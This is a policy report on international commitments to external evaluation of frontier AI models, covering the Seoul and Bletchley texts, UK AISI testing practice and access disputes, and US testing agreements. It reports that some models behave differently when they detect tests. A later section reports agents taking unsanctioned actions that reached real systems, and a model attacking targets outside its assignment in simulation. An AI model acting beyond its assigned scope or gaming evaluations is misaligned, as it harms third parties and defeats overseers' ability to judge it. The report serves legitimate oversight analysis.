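# Government commitments to independent external evaluation of frontier AI models: what they require and how they are verified

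## What governments promised at Seoul in 2024

South Korea and the United Kingdom co-chaired the AI Seoul Summit, the second in a series of international meetings on AI, on 21 and 22 May 2024. On the second day, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union agreed to the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). In paragraph 1.2 they "recognize our increasing role in promoting credible external evaluations" of frontier AI models developed in their jurisdictions, where those models could pose severe risks. An external evaluation is a test of a model, or an assessment of its developer's safety practices, by anyone other than the developer. The statement is a political text, not a treaty. Governments have since pursued external evaluation through state testing institutes, voluntary agreements with companies and, in some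 places, law.

### Frontier models, evaluations and access

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which governments agreed at the first summit, similarly describes frontier models as those that can do a wide variety of tasks and match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. The category changes as models improve, so a model at the frontier in 2024 is well behind it two years later. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, limit the category to systems no more than a year behind the state of the art.

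"Evaluation" can mean several things. Most often, evaluators measure a model's capabilities by giving it tasks, such as finding a software flaw or planning a laboratory procedure, and scoring the results. They can also test its safeguards by trying to get past the refusal training, classifiers and monitoring that stop it from giving dangerous help. Or they can examine the developer, including how it secures its systems, who decides on a release, and whether staff follow the written safety policy. A good result on one of these is little evidence of a good result on the others. For example, a model with strong safeguards may still be dangerous if a thief copies it and removes them.

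A capability test can show that a model is able to complete a dangerous task, but a failed attempt shows only that the evaluator's methods did not get it to succeed in the time available. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that limited access makes false negatives, in which a test misses a capability the model has, more likely. Some models can also now distinguish tests from real use and change their behaviour accordingly, according to a release on the International AI Safety Report that AAP carried as *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). A reassuring test result may therefore not hold once the public has the model.

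Developers run all these tests themselves, usually with better knowledge of the model than any outsider has. They also profit from the release that a bad result might delay. Brundage and colleagues compare this to companies "checking their own homework", which they say has a poor record in other industries. They argue that publishing more does not fully solve the problem, because many relevant details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. An outsider who reads a developer's report often cannot learn the exact conditions of a test, or whether someone softened or withheld an unwelcome finding. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a study of developers' documents on how they manage severe risks, similarly concludes that without binding commitments or independent oversight, outsiders have little basis for judging whether a developer's practices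 are adequate. The developers' conflict of interest is real, although several of the people behind *Frontier AI Auditing* work at organisations that assess AI models and so have an interest in the remedy they propose.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists three main functions for outside assessments, including confirmation and robustness. In confirmation, outsiders check how a developer ran its own tests and whether the evidence supports the conclusions. For robustness, they apply their own methods. Confirmation can expose a bad inference, but it is less likely to reveal a danger that the developer never thought to look for.

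How much either exercise is worth depends heavily on access. Charnock and colleagues sort access to the model itself into the following levels.

| Access to the model | What the evaluator can do | What it adds, and what it risks |
|---|---|---|
| None before release | Test the product that customers use | The developer gives up no secrets, but its guardrails can hide what the model is capable of, limits on use can make the sample too small, and any warning comes after release |
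| Black-box | Send queries before release and read the answers, sometimes with the model's written reasoning | The evaluator can find dangerous capabilities and ways round the safeguards in time to matter, but sees only outputs |
| Grey-box | Also see some internals, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next word | Measurements become less noisy, but an evaluator might work out details of the model's design |
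| White-box | Examine the internals fully and retrain the model on new data | Assessments are likely to be most accurate, but tampering or theft of the weights becomes a greater danger |

The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model. Black-box access varies a good deal in quality. If a developer lets evaluators query a version that never refuses, with the classifiers switched off, the evaluators can estimate the most the model could do for a determined user. If they can test only the version with its safeguards on, they may mistake a refusal for an inability.

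Information and time also matter. An evaluator who knows what went into the training data, what the developer's own tests found and how the safeguards work can test the likely weak points and check the company's claims. Brundage and colleagues want auditors who assess a whole company to see its governance records and how it allocates computing power, and to interview staff. Charnock and colleagues found arrangements ranging from no access before release to more than 20 business days. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, and the British government's AI institute each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025. In a few days an evaluator can run prepared tests, but has little chance to design new ones for that model or to find out why a test went wrong.

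Developers have reasons to limit evaluators' access. An evaluator who learns how to defeat a classifier has information an attacker would want, one who works for several companies may carry know-how between them, and supervising visitors takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues think that controlled interfaces, confidentiality agreements and on-site reading rooms can address most of these problems, as they do in other industries. But some of the technical tools are still too slow or cumbersome for wide use.

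### The Seoul documents and their signatories

Governments issued three texts at Seoul, which the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources published together as *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). On 21 May, the leaders of ten countries and the European Union agreed the Seoul Declaration, a general text on safety, innovation and inclusivity, and annexed to it a Statement of Intent on cooperation in safety science. The promise on external evaluations appears only in the Ministerial Statement of 22 May. The European Union and 27 countries backed that statement: Australia, Canada, Chile, France, Germany, India, Indonesia, Israel, Italy, Japan, Kenya, Mexico, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, Switzerland, Türkiye, Ukraine, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom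 and the United States.

China joined the Bletchley Declaration but was not part of the Seoul agreements six months later, as MLex reported in *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024). Its representatives attended in person and took part in that day's discussions on safety, according to the British hosts' closing press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Brazil and Ireland also joined at Bletchley but are absent from the Seoul list, which adds Mexico and New Zealand.

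### Paragraph 1.2, phrase by phrase

The ministers "recognize our increasing role in promoting" evaluations, but they did not commit to evaluating any models or to making anyone else do so. A government can promote evaluations by passing a law that requires them, but one that had only paid for research, published guidance or hosted a workshop could also claim to have kept the promise. "Increasing" gives a direction but no date or level. The ministers did not specify who must act, on which models, by when, or what happens if they do not. They also provided for no reporting or review, so there is no agreed point at which a signatory has failed.

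The soft wording can be defended. In the preamble, the ministers cited their "different domestic capacities", and most of them had no frontier developer at home to test. They also said that the science needed more data. A firm duty to evaluate might well have attracted fewer signatures, or locked in methods that evaluators would soon have replaced.

The ministers did not say to whom an evaluation should be **"credible"** or what would make it so. The text does not say that the evaluator should have no stake in the result, enough access to find a problem, or freedom to publish it, though a reader might reasonably expect all three.

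In its ordinary meaning, **"external"** excludes only the developer. It covers government evaluation, meaning evaluation by a state body, and evaluation by an independent evaluator, which is neither the developer nor a state body and which the developer does not control. It would also cover evaluation by a contractor that the developer picks, pays and binds to confidentiality, though few people would call that independent.

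The ministers limited the promise to models "developed in our jurisdictions", and very few countries develop frontier models. The sixteen companies that signed a separate set of commitments at the same summit give a rough picture of where frontier developers were at the time. Nine had their headquarters in the United States, two each in South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, and one each in Canada, France and China. Only five of the 27 signatory countries were home to any of these companies, and most of the burden fell on the United States. The promise meant almost nothing in practice for Kenya or Chile in 2024, although people there use the same models and face the same risks. It is also unclear what "developed in" means when a company has its headquarters in one country and its researchers in another, as Google does with its London-based AI laboratory DeepMind.

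Read literally, the ministers' sentence about evaluations covers even a model that a company has built and uses only internally. The previous sentence, about managing risks, refers to "commercially or publicly available" models, but the sentence about evaluations has no such limit.

The ministers did not say who would first judge which models "could pose severe risks", though the obvious way to find out is to evaluate them. In paragraph 1.3 they named the danger that a model could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons. In paragraph 1.4 they named a model's potential to evade human oversight by getting round safeguards, by manipulation and deception, or by copying and adapting itself without human permission. Paragraph 1.4 covers a model's "propensity" as well as its capability, so an evaluator would have to examine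 what the model tends to do when left alone, which is harder to measure than what it can do on request. Neither paragraph lists cyberattacks, although governments had singled out cybersecurity as a special concern at Bletchley.

The ministers also spoke of measuring these capabilities "without appropriate mitigations". The test is therefore what a model could do without its safeguards, so a developer could not easily argue that effective safeguards exempt its model from the promise.

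Computer Weekly wrote in *AI Seoul Summit* that the statement "lacked specificity". The criticism is fair, though some of the missing detail was supposed to come later.

### What was to come next

In paragraph 1.6, the ministers affirmed the "unique role" of AI safety institutes, the state bodies that test advanced models and develop methods for doing so. They planned to share best practices and evaluation datasets "as appropriate" and to work together on safety testing guidelines, through these institutes or through other bodies where a country had none. The institutes have since run joint tests. Paragraph 1.6 does not mention sharing evaluation results, which a country that uses a foreign model would most want to see.

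The other plan concerned thresholds, the levels at which a model's risk would count as severe unless someone reduced it. In paragraph W3 the ministers planned to identify these thresholds with companies, civil society and academics, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the next summit, in France. This committed them only to aim for proposals. An agreed threshold would have given the promise on evaluations much of the precision it lacked, because governments would have had a common way to decide which models needed an outside evaluator. The British press release described the same passage as an agreement, for the first time, "to develop shared risk thresholds", and the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, said that countries would "collaborate to set thresholds where risks become severe".

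### The companies' separate pledges

Companies made a separate set of promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, at Seoul the day before the ministers made theirs. The British and South Korean governments announced the companies' commitments. The official version is on the UK government's page *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which shows that more organisations had joined by February 2025. The original sixteen included nine American companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, xAI and Inflection AI. The others were Samsung Electronics and Naver from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France and Zhipu.ai from China, though the Chinese state did not sign up at Seoul.

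The companies made more concrete commitments than the ministers. According to the copy of their text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), they agreed to assess risks before deploying a model, to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable, and to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit. They also promised that "in the extreme" they would not develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

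The companies promised less on outside evaluation. Their risk assessments "should also consider results from internal and external evaluations as appropriate", with independent evaluators and home governments given as examples of who might carry them out. They affirmed that they would follow current best practice, including external red-teaming, in which outsiders try to make a model misbehave. They also agreed to explain "how, if at all" outsiders take part in assessing their models' risks and their adherence to their own frameworks, so a company could meet this commitment by saying that outsiders take no part.

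Neither text guaranteed that any particular model would be evaluated externally. Governments promised to promote external evaluations, and companies promised to consider the results where appropriate. Companies would also set their own thresholds, with input from their home governments "as appropriate", while governments hoped to propose common ones later.

### The stronger wording at Bletchley

The sentence in paragraph 1.2 has a precedent from the first summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. That summit is best known for the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the European Union joined. In it, governments stressed that developers have "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing. They listed evaluation metrics, testing tools and public expertise among the things their own policies could include, but did not mention external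 evaluation.

A smaller group went further the same week. Leaders of ten countries and the European Union met ten AI companies, and the British chair recorded the outcome in *Safety Testing* (2023). Governments recognised their "increasing role for seeing that external evaluations are undertaken" for frontier models developed within their countries, which is a good deal more than promoting such evaluations. The participants also said that the tests should take place both before and after deployment, and that governments would plan to share the outcomes, where they could do so safely, with other countries where the model would be in use. The Seoul statement included none of these three elements. It added the word "credible", the condition about severe risks, and seventeen more countries.

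The Seoul text is less demanding than the Bletchley one, but its form is stronger. Ministers at Seoul spoke in their own name, whereas the Bletchley wording appears in a chair's summary of a meeting and is qualified by references to local law and national circumstances. One plausible reason for the weaker demands is that Seoul had more signatories, most of them without a frontier developer.

Another may be that the first attempt at government testing had already run into trouble. The United Kingdom launched its AI Safety Institute at Bletchley to do this kind of testing, and four major developers agreed to give it access to their models before release. By late April 2024, three of the four had yet to do so, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's article on the companies' pledges, *AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The British government told the magazine that the Seoul agreements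 "speak for themselves" when asked whether voluntary commitments were enough.

### Paris and New Delhi

The thresholds were due before the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. Ahead of that meeting, the Centre for Future Generations was still urging governments, in *AI risk thresholds*, to take "first steps" towards international thresholds, starting by agreeing that they were needed. This suggests that governments had not yet proposed any.

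*What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British think tank, describes France's change of theme for the meeting as an unexpected turn in a series built around the science of frontier risk. *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, also from RUSI, criticises the programme for leaving out any follow-up with the companies that had promised at Seoul to publish safety frameworks in time for Paris. Fifty-eight countries signed the governments' closing text, the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), including China but not the United States or the United Kingdom, as The Brussels Times reported in *Paris Summit* (2025). Those two governments had done the most to set up state testing of AI models. The British government said the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did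 too little on the harder questions of national security.

*The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*, an angry opinion piece in the newsletter Transformer, argued that Paris was meant to build on Seoul's promises about thresholds and evaluations but "ignored them entirely". That looks right on thresholds and evaluations, but another thing promised at Seoul did arrive on time. This was the International AI Safety Report, a scientific survey that the ministers had said they looked forward to.

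The next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, moved further from the Seoul commitments. Nidhi Singh, in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, a collection from the think tank Carnegie India, describes a change in focus from existential risk at Bletchley to the real-world impact of AI at New Delhi. Brookings, in *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), describes a shift from safety towards adoption and development. The official text, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), supports both accounts. In it, the participants recognised the importance of security in AI systems, of "industry-led voluntary measures" and of a voluntary Trusted AI Commons, a shared platform for tools, benchmarks and best practices. The text contains no sentence on external evaluation or risk thresholds.

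Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reports that 88 countries and organisations endorsed the nonbinding declaration, while the ministry lists 92. The ministry's list includes China, the United States and the United Kingdom, as well as every country that signed the Seoul Ministerial Statement except Nigeria and Türkiye. Companies also made voluntary pledges in New Delhi. ThePrint's *Leading AI firms, Indian innovators make ‘New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments’* (2026) says these cover multilingual and contextual evaluations and better data on how people use AI. Testing whether a model works well in Hindi or Swahili is useful, and the Seoul ministers had asked for testing that takes account of linguistic diversity, but it is different from testing whether the model can help someone make a weapon.

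So the promise of paragraph 1.2 still stands as the ministers wrote it. The signatories did not renew it at New Delhi, and the thresholds that would have sharpened it never came out of the summits. Any substance it has comes from what individual governments did at home, or did together in smaller groups. Their arrangements differ a great deal, and "external evaluation" can describe nearly all of them. Five questions help to tell them apart:

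1. Who evaluates, and who pays? The evaluator may be a state institute on public money, a charity or a firm on the developer's payroll. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose financial ties and to observe a waiting period when they move to or from industry, and they want ways of paying for audits that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.
2. What access does the evaluator get? This covers the model, the information about it and the time allowed, and also whether the developer can refuse or withdraw any of these.
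3. What standard does the evaluator apply? It might be a law, a published technical standard, the developer's own safety policy or simply the evaluator's judgement. A developer that writes its own standard can also loosen it.
4. Who sees the findings? A full report may go only to the company or to a government, with a summary or nothing at all for the public.
5. What follows from them? A bad result might stop a release, trigger a fine, lead to a quiet repair or change nothing.

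## The United Kingdom: a state institute that tests by agreement

The United Kingdom tests frontier models through the AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The government launched it at Bletchley in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Its founding document, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, describes its job as building evidence on which governments can base policy, so that progress in AI does not surprise them. The government renamed the institute in February 2025. Kyle (2025), then technology secretary, told a parliamentary committee that the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

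Taxpayers fund the institute. *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, an Associated Press report carried by WSOC-TV, puts the budget of its American counterpart at about $10 million a year, one-eighth of AISI's, which implies roughly $80 million for AISI. In October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit AISI with attracting top technical staff even though it pays less than the private sector. Because its funding is public, AISI does not need fees from the companies whose models it tests, but it does need their permission to test them.

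### Access without a power to demand it

No British law requires developers to give AISI access to their models, so access depends on agreements with individual companies. Microsoft, for example, announced one in May 2026, according to Geo News' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access*. Access improved after the slow start of early 2024. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a minister telling the House of Lords in June 2026 that AISI had been one of "only a handful of organisations" with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release.

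Companies also benefit from agreeing to these tests. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, a 2024 account of its methods, the AI Security Institute (AISI) offered developers feedback on specific attacks that their safeguards should withstand, and noted that state evaluators can draw on national security expertise when they design tests. An outside check by a government body may also reassure customers, and cooperation gives ministers less reason to legislate.

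In the same account AISI set out what an evaluator needs from a developer:

- a "helpful only" version of the model, which follows harmful requests, as well as the version meant for the public
- the ability to switch safeguards on and off, and to train the model further through the developer's systems
- regular discussions with the company's own testers, including their results
- a guarantee that the company will not log AISI's queries, since a developer that saw the test questions could train a model to pass them

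This is more than ordinary black-box access, but AISI does not ask for the model weights. To protect the companies' secrets, AISI gives each developer and each pre-release test a code name and limits information to named groups of staff.

AISI also needs time. It described three tiers of testing, in which a worrying result at one tier leads to the next.

| Tier | What AISI does | How long it takes |
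|---|---|---|
| Light | Runs automated tests across many areas, with low confidence that they find the most the model can do | A few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting |
| Standard | Adapts prompts and tools to the model, develops new attacks and brings in some expert testers | One to two weeks |
| Elevated | Has experts probe the model at length, and may compare people who use it with people who have only ordinary tools such as internet search | Several weeks |

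AISI called these tiers a work in progress and an ideal, and practice has sometimes fallen well short of them. In 2025 AISI had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is less than it had allowed for even the lightest tier once checks and reporting are included. To save time, staff design the tests, review them and draft the form of the report before they receive the model. This also makes it harder to pick a convenient measure after seeing the results.

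AISI reports what a model did, usually in comparison with human experts or earlier models, and leaves others to decide whether that is acceptable. It does not declare models safe or give developers a pass or fail. In 2024 it wrote that the science was "too nascent" for evaluations to serve as certification, and it had only begun to work out which capabilities should trigger action.

### From start to finish: Claude Mythos Preview

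Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The AI Security Institute (AISI) published its own results that month in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The tests predated the announcement, as AISI had been building progressively harder ones since 2023.

AISI began with capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model has to break into a computer system and find a hidden piece of text, the flag. A program can score each attempt by checking whether the model returned the right text. Mythos Preview continued the steady improvement of earlier models on these challenges. But each challenge is fairly self-contained, whereas a real intruder has to string many actions together and recover from mistakes.

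AISI uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks. One of them, "The Last Ones", represents a company's network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take human experts about 20 hours. The AI model works as an agent, meaning that software around it lets it use tools, see the results and choose its next action. It can continue until it controls the whole network or reaches AISI's limit of 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes).

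Mythos Preview was the first model to take over the network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, according to The Decoder. Performance was still rising when the computing budget ran out, so a larger budget might have produced better results.

In May, AISI tested a newer checkpoint, a later saved version of the same model, which completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched the April result on "The Last Ones", with 3 of 10. AISI noted that capabilities can jump between versions of one model without a new release. A government that tests a model only once, before launch, can therefore have an outdated result for a product that still has the same name.

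Ten attempts is a small sample. Three successes are compatible with a true success rate from about 7 to 65 per cent, and six with a rate from about 26 to 88 per cent. If the two checkpoints were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap this wide more than a third of the time. The success on "Cooling Tower" makes a real improvement more likely, but these figures are not enough to conclude that the model became twice as capable in a month.

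AISI's ranges are small networks with no defences, and the model starts with a foothold inside. AISI therefore showed that Mythos Preview can plan and carry out a long intrusion when nobody is trying to stop it. AISI did not test whether the model could get into a well-run company, avoid detection or keep going after defenders cut off its first route. Outside the laboratory, repeated failures can also alert the target. But many real organisations have poor defences, and an attacker with a 30 per cent chance of success can try many of them.

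Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* records the sceptical argument that GPT-5.5 was on par with Mythos Preview on various cyber tests, yet its launch led to no catastrophe. That was a fair point against the most dramatic predictions, but it is weaker after the autumn of 2026. In October, governments and companies shut down websites after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that much of the web uses. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs that there had been more AI-assisted cyberattacks that month than in the previous six combined, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. These events suggest that the skills AISI was measuring have practical uses, though neither shows that a model can do in a defended network what Mythos Preview did in the range.

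### Agents that went beyond their task

The Mythos evaluation measured what a model can do on request. AISI later also studied "propensity", the Seoul ministers' term for what models do without being asked.

In late July 2026 AISI ran agents based on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on tasks that involved finding software vulnerabilities, with live internet access. It recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. Some agents reached real systems outside the test, but AISI found no resulting harm. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, according to *Politico*, an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. This alone does not show that Mythos 5 breaks rules more often, since one run can produce several actions and the total depends on how many runs each model had.

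The incidents expose a difficulty in AISI's method. An evaluator learns most about a model by removing its safeguards and giving it realistic tools, but this also lets an agent do the most damage. Simulation avoids that damage, and AISI used a full simulation to test GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it. In 29.2 per cent of runs with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off, Astra attacked targets outside its assignment through software those targets relied on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 per cent of runs. The Next Web reported these results in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

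Nobody had asked for the attacks, so they are evidence of how the model behaves as well as how skilled it is. Customers would not necessarily see such behaviour in 29 per cent of similar tasks, because the public product has its classifiers on. Astra may also have recognised that it was in a simulation and acted differently as a result.

### What AISI publishes and what it keeps back

AISI publishes results for some models, such as Mythos Preview, and broader findings in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It also makes Inspect, the software it uses to run its tests, freely available.

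AISI shares much of the detail only with the developer. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that AISI has identified dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release. AI minister Kanishka Narayan told Computer Weekly that the institute works directly with developers to "find vulnerabilities and fix them before they are widely used". Confidentiality keeps these flaws from attackers, but it also usually prevents the public from checking how serious a flaw was or whether the company fixed it before launch. Results can also become public only after launch, as the Astra figures did on 28 September 2026.

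AISI also withholds some information from developers. It does not want to reveal its full testing methods, and in 2024 it was still working out how to tell developers about findings that involve national security.

Even Parliament has faced delays in arranging a meeting with AISI. On 7 September 2026, the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026) wrote to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, to ask for urgent arrangements because its July request had not been confirmed until that week.

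A bad result does not oblige anyone to act, either. Ritchie points out in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that AISI can advise a developer to reduce a risk but cannot compel it to. The developer decides whether to delay a release, strengthen a safeguard or go ahead.

### The American request of September 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 without letting AISI test it first, which showed that relying on a developer's consent might not be enough. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that this caused concern within the government and AISI. British officials feared a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

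Later that month, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with AISI until the US government had tested them. Politico cited two unnamed sources, a senior American official and a person with knowledge of the matter. A British official then confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. This is fairly strong evidence that the request existed, though nobody has published its text.

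The American official said the government wanted to review the models and secure American systems before partners received them, "because they're American companies", and called this its policy for every new frontier model, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. The policy had some basis in an executive order from early June. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* says the order provided for a voluntary preview of certain models, giving the US government access before any other trusted partner. Days after the order, the administration went much further and directed Anthropic to cut off foreign users from its newest models.

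British officials played down the effect of the request and stressed that the two governments were working closely together. De Zoete had already acknowledged in a letter to a parliamentary committee that AISI had no access to Mythos 5.1. He added that the institute still saw some of the world's most capable models before release, including GPT-6 Astra.

Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment on Politico's report. According to enikos.gr's *ΗΠΑ*, a Greek account of the Politico story, Anthropic said when it announced Mythos 5.1 that the model was available only to a set of American organisations, and that it was working with the US government to extend access to other partners at home and abroad. This is consistent with the request but does not prove that the request was the reason for the limited access.

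Under a rule that American testers go first, AISI could still test a model before launch if the Americans finished early. But evaluators often have only days, so in practice AISI may get the model after the public does. The two governments had also agreed in April 2024 that their institutes would share access to models.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its request and that developers could again give AISI early access. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* repeats the Telegraph's explanation that lobbying by Narayan led to the reversal. LBC calls the original measure a ban, although the September reports described a request. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) says the White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond when Reuters asked them about the reversal.

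AISI may have regained access, but it has no more right to it than before. Its agreements are with companies and do not protect its access if another government objects.

### Whether to give testers legal powers

Defenders of the voluntary system argue that it is quick and that companies are more open with a body that cannot punish them. AISI started testing without waiting for an act of Parliament, and it can change its tests as soon as models change. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* warns that turning AISI into a regulator would threaten its status as a trusted technical body. This is plausible, because AISI wants a company's own experts to explain how they got the most out of a model and what worried them. The company might well be less open if the answers could lead to a ban.

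An evaluator that relies on a company's goodwill for access to its next model could also become reluctant to criticise that company. AISI's published work shows little sign of this, and its August and September findings were embarrassing for Anthropic and OpenAI. But outsiders see only the findings that AISI decides to release, so they cannot rule out such reluctance.

Critics of the system want guaranteed access to models and someone with the power to act on test results. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (14 September 2026). Two months later, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in British safeguards, including no statutory powers for access to models, no independent verification of developers'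 safety claims, and no power to halt a deployment. The committee noted that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when AISI and a company disagree about safety.

Developers had told the committee that they would not release unsafe models. But the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* explains that companies use different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them. The committee therefore proposed a new regulator, separate from AISI, that could order a developer to let outsiders check its safety claims. The regulator could also stop high-risk training runs and tests, and hold back or ban a release. If a company could not control the risks of a service already in use, the regulator could shut that service down.

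Ministers would decide which risks are acceptable, AISI would supply the technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the rules. This largely answers the Tony Blair Institute's objection, since AISI would not become the enforcer. The think tank favours a narrow, flexible law on frontier AI, with most technical details left to specialist bodies. The campaign group ControlAI had earlier proposed making AISI the regulator, which is harder to reconcile with candid exchanges between engineers. Even with this separation, companies may become guarded with AISI if its evidence can lead the regulator to block a product.

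A harder problem for any British law is that most leading developers have their headquarters in the United States or China, beyond British jurisdiction, as the committee acknowledged. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in the United Kingdom, but a company might keep its best model out of the country rather than comply, leaving AISI with nothing to test and British firms with worse tools. If the US government told an American company to withhold a model that British law required it to hand over, the company would probably disobey Britain. A statute would have strengthened Britain's position in September 2026, but it might not have secured access to Mythos 5.1.

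The government has been reluctant to legislate. ControlAI says ministers had already promised, in response to the AI Opportunities Action Plan, to put AISI on a statutory footing. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether AISI would get statutory powers, the minister Feryal Clark replied only that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). Narayan gave much the same answer in April 2026 and described AISI's role as building evidence to inform government decisions (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Regulation at the point of use suits a hospital's diagnostic software better than a frontier model, whose dangers may arise during testing, before anyone has put it to a particular use. By August, after agents had crossed the boundaries of AISI's own tests, Narayan still defended voluntary testing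 but declined to rule out a law.

In de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), sent at the end of November, AISI's two directors wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence showed they would be adequate for much more capable systems. Burnham told MPs that oversight by independent experts should be one of four guardrails for AI, along with human control, transparency and keeping the technology from "bad actors". He wants the G20 countries to agree a compact on AI at their summit in Manchester in November 2027, but conceded that the world could not wait until then to act.

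## The United States: voluntary testing and the White House Accord

Most frontier developers are in the United States, so the Seoul promise depends more on US policy than on any other country's. Federal policy has two parts. Government staff test some models before release, with the developers' consent, and six companies have promised in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to bring in their own outside auditors. Both parts are voluntary for now, though Congress is considering a bill, the FRONTIER Act, that includes independent evaluation.

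### The testing agreements

President Joe Biden created the US AI Safety Institute in 2023 within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), complaining of "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* described its main role as more or less unchanged. CAISI kept the job of reaching voluntary agreements with developers and testing models for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand*.

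OpenAI and Anthropic made the first agreements in 2024, giving NIST access to their major new models before and after public release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or include all frontier developers.

On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, but not with Meta. It had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit Lutnick's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

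NIST says developers "frequently" give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, but does not say they always do. These models are similar to the "helpful only" versions that Britain's AISI requests. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, where evaluators can use weapons knowledge that they could not show to most company staff. Specialists from other agencies may take part, and they give regular feedback through the interagency TRAINS Taskforce.

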